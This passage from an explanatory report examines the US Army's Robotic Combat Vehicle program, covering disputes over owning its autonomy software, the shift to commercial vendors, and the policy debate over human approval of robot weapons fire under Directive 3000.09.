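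### The dispute over ownership

Dean wanted the Army to keep control of the software so that it would not depend on one company. He also objected to paying for software as a service, because the Army would owe money each time it wanted a change, and one industry source agreed. The Army considered buying individual algorithms for a one-time payment and adding them to RTK.

Another industry source told Breaking Defense that some software companies would not sell on those terms because their work would end up inside a flawed system. The source believed the Army was protecting its own investment by acting as integrator, supplier and buyer at once, and said the Army had dismissed commercial software as too expensive "without actually running a competitive process". Federal law favors commercial products where they are feasible.

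The Army's record gave companies some reason to doubt it as an integrator. It had recently canceled a long-range howitzer it was developing in-house, and had handed a troubled air-defense vehicle to industry, which got it into service. In its version of the fiscal 2025 defense policy bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee said several commercial products already offered advanced ground autonomy. The committee was "concerned" that the Army kept funding RTK and urged it to reconsider.

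Neither side had much evidence about whether commercial software would be cheaper than RTK, because the Army had not asked for bids. Companies charge for changes, but the Army was also paying its own engineers and contractors to change RTK. The senators' language showed that commercial products existed, but not that they worked off road. The industry sources were anonymous and stood to gain from a competition.

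*The Road Ahead Is Unmanned*, a Harvard policy paper by Luber and Navas (2025), made a fuller case for buying commercial software by default. They proposed a list of approved vendors, with open standards so that the Pentagon could switch between them. Their best evidence was that software from self-driving highway trucks had also worked in a military pickup, but they acknowledged that off-road driving remained harder. Luber had worked for the defense company Anduril, which held one of the Army's contracts for RCV software.

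That contract was part of Ground Vehicle Autonomous Pathways, a project the Army ran through the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. Through the project, the Army was paying eight companies for RCV software while it planned to use its own. Forterra, Kodiak Robotics, Neya Systems and Overland AI worked on navigation, Applied Intuition and Scale AI on machine learning, and Anduril and Palantir on integrating the software.

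Companies complained that they could see no route from these contracts into the RCV. Dean conceded that they had a right to be confused but said the Army had a plan. He said it did not intend to pick a winner and would periodically review each investment and decide whether to continue it. Breaking Defense reported that the Army then called an industry day for 20 November 2024 and promised to present a "technology roadmap" there. Less than six months later, the Army halted the RCV. The companies were right that the contracts would not put their software into a fielded RCV, though the work may have helped some of them win later awards.

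### Commercial software on Army vehicles

By August 2025 the Army was openly moving away from RTK. Lt. Gen. Robert Rasch, who ran the Army's rapid capabilities office, said it would "bring in the best of industry" for the Human Machine Integrated Formation, a project to add robots to ordinary units. Breaking Defense's *Army negotiating contract for autonomy software for robotic initiative* (2025) reported that he was negotiating with a company he did not name to put commercial software into two platoons of existing robots. Soldiers were to take them to Fort Irwin between October and December 2026. Rasch wanted one operator to control four robots, whereas each robot in the 2024 trials had needed a driver and a gunner.

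That autumn the Army hired AeroVironment to supply the project's software for planning missions and commanding the robots. By December the deal was in doubt. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said the Army's acquisition chief would decide in 2026 which parts of the project were still useful. It is unclear whether the Fort Irwin rotation went ahead.

The larger test of commercial driving software was Unmanned Systems (UxS) Autonomy. On 27 August 2025 the Army awarded Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI three agreements worth about $15.5 million in total, according to *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025). Each company was to fit its software to Infantry Squad Vehicles, which are light, open trucks, and give the vehicles to soldiers to evaluate in May 2026.

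The companies had different backgrounds. Forterra had adapted software from self-driving trucks. Overland AI grew out of robotics research at the University of Washington, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already tested its software in an off-road driving program. Scout AI put the most emphasis on artificial intelligence. Its chief executive, Colby Adcock, said the award showed that the Army wanted to "leapfrog legacy automation systems" (Minadeo, 2025, *Army to put together, test out, autonomous ISVs*). Textron, the reported winner of the RCV competition, was to help Scout install its software.

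Minadeo also reported that the program would run for 16 months, including six with an Army unit. Scout said in its announcement that the Army might eventually buy up to $150 million in vehicles. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll often cited another company, Applied Intuition, which had made an Infantry Squad Vehicle self-driving in ten days. The speed of that installation is impressive, but it does not show how often a soldier would have to take over on rough ground.

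In December 2025 Miller confirmed to Breaking Defense that RTK was finished. He also said the Army had changed the three UxS agreements so that the companies could bring any vehicle they wanted. The change let them use vehicles that suited their software, but it also made the test harder to interpret, because a better suspension can make up for worse software. If every company drove the same truck, differences in performance would come mostly from the software and sensors.

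### Thin results, new orders

The Army does not seem to have published results from the demonstrations planned for May 2026, but later awards give some indirect evidence of how the companies' software performed. Forterra and Overland AI both won places in the breaching and infantry resupply efforts that summer. Forterra is also a partner in American Rheinmetall's supply robot for Project Sustainment, according to FleetOwner's *American Rheinmetall secures contract for autonomous hybrid UGVs supporting U.S. Army sustainment* (2026). Scout AI is not among the companies named in the three efforts, but it may not have bid or may be working as a subcontractor. The Army was also choosing whole vehicles, so the awards don't reflect software quality alone.

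Overland AI has described what its vehicles did in African Lion, a 2026 exercise in Morocco. MilitaryLeak's *Overland AI demos combat capabilities with autonomous ground vehicles during African Lion* (2026), which appears to be based on the company's own text, reports that one vehicle fired to cover another that was clearing a wire obstacle, and that the vehicles got past berms, ditches and minefields. Ditches are a hard test, as the lidar example shows. But organizers usually lay out an exercise lane in advance, and the claim would be stronger with a count of how often soldiers had to take control.

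In June 2026 the Marine Corps ordered about a dozen self-driving vehicles from Overland AI for $20 million, with delivery in about nine months. The vehicles will first carry supplies for units that shoot down drones, according to Seck's *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles* (2026). Byron Boots, the company's chief executive, called it the first production agreement that the US military had signed directly with a ground autonomy company, and said the "tech maturity is really there". Luber and Navas had already listed a Marine missile launcher that drives without a crew, so the Overland order was not the first production contract for a driverless ground vehicle. An investment blog, Nexithon Technologies' *The First Robot Contract* (2026), puts the order's value at $25 million by October.

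If the original order was for 12 vehicles, the price was about $1.7 million each, more than twice the $650,000 ceiling the Army set for the RCV's cheaper successor. That price may include spare parts, training and support, so the vehicles themselves could cost much less. Still, the Marines paid for software good enough to haul supplies, which is easier than scouting ahead of tanks.

Companies also find integration hard. Pat Acox, a vice president at Forterra, said a company could get a new payload to communicate with a robot in a few weeks, but getting them to work as one system took "months of real testing" (Sanchez, 2026, *Forterra selected for Infantry Last Tactical Mile program*). Acox gave the example of jamming equipment, which can disrupt the robot's own navigation and radios. Some of the trouble that companies blamed on the Army's piecemeal approach would probably have arisen whoever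 managed the integration.

### Setting the rules instead of writing the code

The Army still wanted to avoid depending on one supplier. Miller planned to show companies a draft "autonomy reference architecture" by mid-January 2026. Such a document generally defines the parts of a robot's software and the messages between them, so that a buyer can replace one company's part with another's. Miller wanted the companies' advice on how robots should communicate and how to avoid creating a second RTK.

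In a February 2026 briefing, the Army's new Mission Autonomy office said it would first seek to adopt what industry sells, then modify it where possible, and develop software only as a last resort. The office's head, Brig. Gen. Anthony Gibbs, later told companies to use open interfaces rather than proprietary ones. He wanted a common control system that would let a unit give orders to a group of robots much as it would to soldiers, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up*.

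Common interfaces address Dean's worry about dependence better than his worry about fees. They let the Army replace a supplier whose software drives badly or costs too much. But the Army cannot change a supplier's software unless it also buys the rights, so it may still have to pay for each improvement. Common interfaces also don't make a vehicle better at detecting obstacles such as ditches. The Pentagon still listed autonomous obstacle avoidance among the capabilities it was looking for in a demonstration planned for October 2026 (Harper, 2026, *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*).

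At Gibbs's talk, an audience member who had worked on Army robotics for several years asked, "Is this just another reset?" Gibbs replied that the technology, the Army's way of buying and the urgency had all changed, and pointed to $49 billion of venture investment in defense and dual-use technology in 2025. That investment is a change from the RCV's early years, but it reflects investors' expectations and doesn't measure what the software can do.

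Oversight of the Army's autonomy work has kept changing. In November 2025 the Army put its autonomy office under the executive for aviation programs. It moved the office to a different portfolio in May 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Army makes new tweaks to acquisition portfolios, realigns autonomy office* (2026). The Pentagon also appointed its own manager for unmanned systems. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* includes ground robots and autonomy software among the manager's responsibilities.

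On 1 October 2026, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle signed a memo ordering two more changes, as Scanlon reported in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). One was to give a single acquisition executive authority over buying the Army's priority autonomous systems. If that executive takes over Gibbs's office, the office will have had three parent organizations in about a year.

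In the other change, the Army renamed Futures and Concepts Command the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and said a three-star general would lead it (Lawrence, 2026, *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command*). The command will work out how units should use autonomous systems, and the acquisition executive will buy them. The RCV began under a similar division of work in 2018.

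## How much the vehicles should do without a human

An armed ground robot has to drive, find and identify targets, and fire at the right ones. Software could do any of these jobs and leave the rest to a crew, but people use "autonomy" for all of them. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out that they also disagree about what an "autonomous weapon" is. Hardly anyone in the Army objects to robots that drive themselves, and the dispute over driving was about whether to field them before they could do it well. With targeting, the main worry is how far a gunner can rely on the software. Only the decision to fire raises the question of whether a human must make it.

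### Field early or wait

By mid-2024 Army officials accepted that soldiers would need to steer the first RCVs most of the time. Brig. Gen. Geoffrey Norman of the Next Generation Combat Vehicle team wanted to field them anyway so units could start experimenting, though he told Breaking Defense, "It's not going to be perfect." Doug Bush, the Army's acquisition chief, was not surprised by the trouble with the radio link, because this was the first such robot the Army meant to keep. Maj. Gen. Glenn Dean of the ground combat office argued that the Army was not making "irrevocable decisions," because it was buying a flat deck with power and data connections and could change what went on top.

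Their argument depends on a unit learning things from owning a robot that it would not learn from borrowing one. Soldiers who keep a vehicle for a year find out how often it breaks and what they use it for when program staff aren't watching. The trials had already revealed surprises, such as how much robots helped in defense at Fort Benning, so more time with soldiers would probably have revealed others.

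An industry source warned that a rushed program could field "garbage" RCVs that soldiers would discard, and later upgrades might not persuade them to use the vehicles again. A second objection was that practice could not fix the radio link, which forced crews to stay close behind their robots, where they were in danger.

Both sides had a stake in the argument, since the officials were defending their program and some of the companies wanted to sell it software. But the program's price weakens the officials' case for learning by breaking things, which makes more sense with much cheaper robots. The Army planned to spend just over $900 million on RCV development between fiscal 2023 and 2029.

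Ukraine has tried early fielding on a far larger scale. Its units use many small, inexpensive ground robots, mostly under remote control, to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, and sometimes to fight. In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, using only ground robots and flying drones. In 2025 a unit of the 3rd Assault Brigade said that a robot with a machine gun had held a position for about 45 days, returning regularly for charging and maintenance. Both accounts come from the brigades themselves, which had reason to publicize successes.

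Even so, Ukraine's experience is good evidence that robots can be useful before they can drive themselves, though it is weaker evidence that the RCV would be. Hauling supplies and holding a position are closer to the easier first jobs that the Army was considering than to scouting ahead of an armored column. Much of the front also moves slowly, which gives operators more time to find shelter and set up their links than they would have in an armored brigade on the attack.

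### Finding and identifying targets

Targeting software first detects an object, then recognizes it as, say, a tank rather than a truck, and then tries to identify the model. The Army calls this aided target recognition because the software marks possible targets on a screen and a soldier checks them.

The check matters because even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms when real targets are rare. Suppose a robot scans 1,000 objects, of which ten are enemy vehicles. If the software flags 90 percent of the enemy vehicles and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else, it flags nine enemy vehicles and about ten wrecks, farm trucks and friendly vehicles. It classifies about 99 percent of the objects correctly, yet more than half of its alerts are wrong. A gunner can dismiss the false alerts, but a robot that fired at every alert would shoot at more wrong targets than enemy vehicles.

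The Army's best-known project of this kind, the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS), caused a public dispute. It was meant to let combat vehicles acquire, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than crews could manually. After the Army invited companies to discuss the project in February 2019, the news site Quartz reported that the Army wanted to turn tanks into "AI-powered killing machines". The Army then revised its notice to companies to say that the project had to follow Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and that the policy had not changed. Project officials said the software would alert the crew to possible targets, but a soldier would judge whether they were hostile and decide whether to fire.

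The Army's reply addressed who would fire, but not how carefully a hurried gunner would check the software's suggestions. People under time pressure tend to accept what a machine proposes. The gunner would have as long as before to examine each target if ATLAS only sped up the search, but the soldier's approval could become a formality if it shortened the examination too. The Army's goal of a threefold gain covered the whole sequence and did not specify which steps would take less time.

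Targeting software has since worked in a team of robots. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reported in November 2026 that four autonomous ground vehicles had detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats in a DARPA test at Fort Knox, Kentucky, the month before. DARPA said in a blog post quoted in the article that the vehicles cooperated to cross hilly ground and search it for the enemy. A human operator "has to approve any type of engagement", according to the article.

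This goes well beyond the Fort Carson trial of 2020, when target recognition worked only while the robot stood still. But simulated threats on a training range are easier to find than camouflaged vehicles among decoys and civilian traffic. A count of false alarms and missed targets would be a better measure of the software than the fact that it found some targets.

A House bill of July 2026 would require commanders to confirm AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years after enactment, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). If the robot's own video counts as a non-AI source, a gunner could comply by looking at the screen. Otherwise, the unit would need a second sensor or an observer and would lose some of the speed that ATLAS was supposed to provide.

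### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Journalists and officials often say that US policy requires a "human in the loop", which usually means a person must approve each attack. In 2024, for example, Breaking Defense wrote that even a self-driving RCV would need its radio link so that humans could stay in the loop for firing, "per US policy".

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" by the people in charge of a weapon. It does not define "appropriate", and the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in it. A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing where and when to send a weapon, without approving each shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons,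 contrary to some news reports.

The directive's requirements depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon is one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find them, track them and time the shot. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of one model. How the vehicle drives does not affect the weapon's category, and the directive does not cover unarmed vehicles.

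For an armed ground robot, the rules work out roughly like this:

| What the robot does | Category | Special senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks and fires at a vehicle that a gunner has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Shoots down drones attacking it, while an operator can intervene | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Finds and fires at any tank of a certain model | Autonomous | Yes, before formal development and again before fielding |

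In the senior review, three top officials must approve the weapon before development and again before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon can keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or ask an operator for further input if it can't. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

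The exemption for drone defense is important for ground robots because it covers operator-supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles by attacking "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people. An enemy drone clearly qualifies. A crewed missile launcher threatening the robot is a harder case, because attacking it would probably kill the crew.

An RCV whose gunner selected every target would not have needed the senior review. A version that chose its own ground targets would have needed it, although the Army could have tried that version in early experiments first, since the review applies only to formal development and fielding. Avoiding the review gives program managers a practical reason to keep a gunner involved, even though the directive does not require one. The Army did keep humans involved. Fox News' *Soldier-controlled autonomous robots call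 for fire in test, attack targets* reported that the M113 surrogates scouted and called for artillery or mortar fire, but attacked only when humans directed them to.

It is hard to tell how strict the review is. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Four years later the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

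The rules may also change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the January 2023 version still seems to be the latest public one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon must notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change, so lawmakers may learn of a new version before the public does.

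### The case for a human decision

Sen. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, warned that a hasty rewrite of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his June 2026 letter, in which he added that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in the country where such an incident happened. An enemy would then have a reason to trick a robot into causing one. This is a good argument for a human check, because a person may notice when a decoy or altered marking has fooled the software.

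Gen. James Rainey, who led Army Futures Command, wanted robots to make first contact with the enemy, but said that ethical decisions in combat were the responsibility of humans. "We're never going to offload that on a robot," he said in 2023 (Judson 2023, *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans*). Under the directive, people who authorize or operate an autonomous weapon must still follow the law of war. But a commander who releases a robot into an area may not be able to predict which vehicle it will attack. The commander would then be answerable for a choice that no person made, which is the strongest reason to require a person to select the target.

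Critics doubt that the current wording secures this. Human Rights Watch (2023) said the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 directive, whose phrase about human judgment it kept. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, explained that the phrase had been central to the US position in talks at the United Nations, so changing it would have been significant. Other governments want more, and forty-two states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. In November 2026, governments agreed to start drafting international rules.

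Congress is considering its own rules on human control of weapons. Sen. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). A House bill on AI-generated targets would also require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses. Any one of these would satisfy the requirement, and oversight could mean watching a weapon that chooses its own targets.

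Requiring approval also does not guarantee a good decision. An RCV gunner sees the target on a screen, through a camera that may be bouncing over rough ground and a radio link that may be failing. If the picture is too poor to tell a tank from a tractor, the gunner's approval adds little protection unless the rules require the gunner to hold fire when in doubt.

### The case for letting software fire

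The main military argument for letting the vehicles fire without human permission is that an enemy could jam their communications. A robot that needs permission to fire cannot fire when it loses its link, so an enemy could disarm a whole platoon of robots without hitting one. The Congressional Research Service's primer gives the ability to operate where communications are poor or absent as the expected advantage of autonomous weapons.

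Delay on the link can also cause a shot to miss, as Dean feared, but software can correct for much of this without choosing the target. The gunner selects a target vehicle, and the robot tracks it and times the shot, which the directive treats as semi-autonomous. This also helps somewhat with jamming, since the robot could continue attacking a target the gunner selected before the link failed.

Sometimes an attack comes too fast for a human to approve each shot. A small attack drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour covers 500 meters in 18 seconds, and several may arrive together. The House bill exempts missile defense, and the directive exempts some defensive weapons from senior review partly for this reason. The case for autonomous fire is strongest against drones, because an incoming drone is relatively easy to identify and has nobody aboard.

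The case for letting a robot fire without a human is much weaker for a scout looking for vehicles near a village. A scout that loses its link can stop, hide or retreat. If it holds fire, the Army may lose a robot, but if it fires at the wrong vehicle, it may kill civilians or friendly soldiers. Supporters could reply that the enemy won't be so careful, and the White House memorandum accuses competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. That may be a reason to expect fast attacks, but it doesn't make American software better at distinguishing military vehicles from civilian ones.

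### What a wargame adds

RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon, tested some of these ideas in a tabletop wargame. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial game in which American and Russian forces fought company-sized battles. They changed the rules and combat statistics to allow for remotely operated vehicles, fully autonomous ones, and vehicles whose software gave crews a better picture of the battlefield. Players could also use countermeasures such as jamming.

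Compared with autonomous and crewed vehicles, remotely operated ones had clear disadvantages that an opponent could exploit, according to a summary by ALLPCB, a circuit-board company. The source is weak, but the result is plausible and fits what soldiers found in the trials. *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks are* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2021) noted that the game also raised the question of whether commanders would treat expensive robots as too valuable to lose. They might have treated the RCV that way, given its reported price.

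A wargame can show how people behave once they know the rules. Players look for weaknesses, so if they keep attacking the link between a robot and its crew, a real enemy probably would too. But the designers decide beforehand how well the software works and what jamming does. If the rules let an autonomous vehicle identify targets reliably, it will do so in every game, so the results cannot show that real software is ready to fire without a human. Tarraf and colleagues acknowledged that both the play and the representation of AI could be more realistic.

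In an earlier Army wargame, robots extended an infantry platoon's reach from 500 meters to 5,000, which increased the area it had to control about a hundredfold, according to Breaking Defense (2019). Ted Maciuba, an Army robotics official, credited a "platoon artificial intelligence cloud" that let soldiers control the robots across that area. The result depended on an assumed control range that crews did not reach at Fort Irwin in 2024, where they used real radios and could control their robots from 2,000 meters at most.
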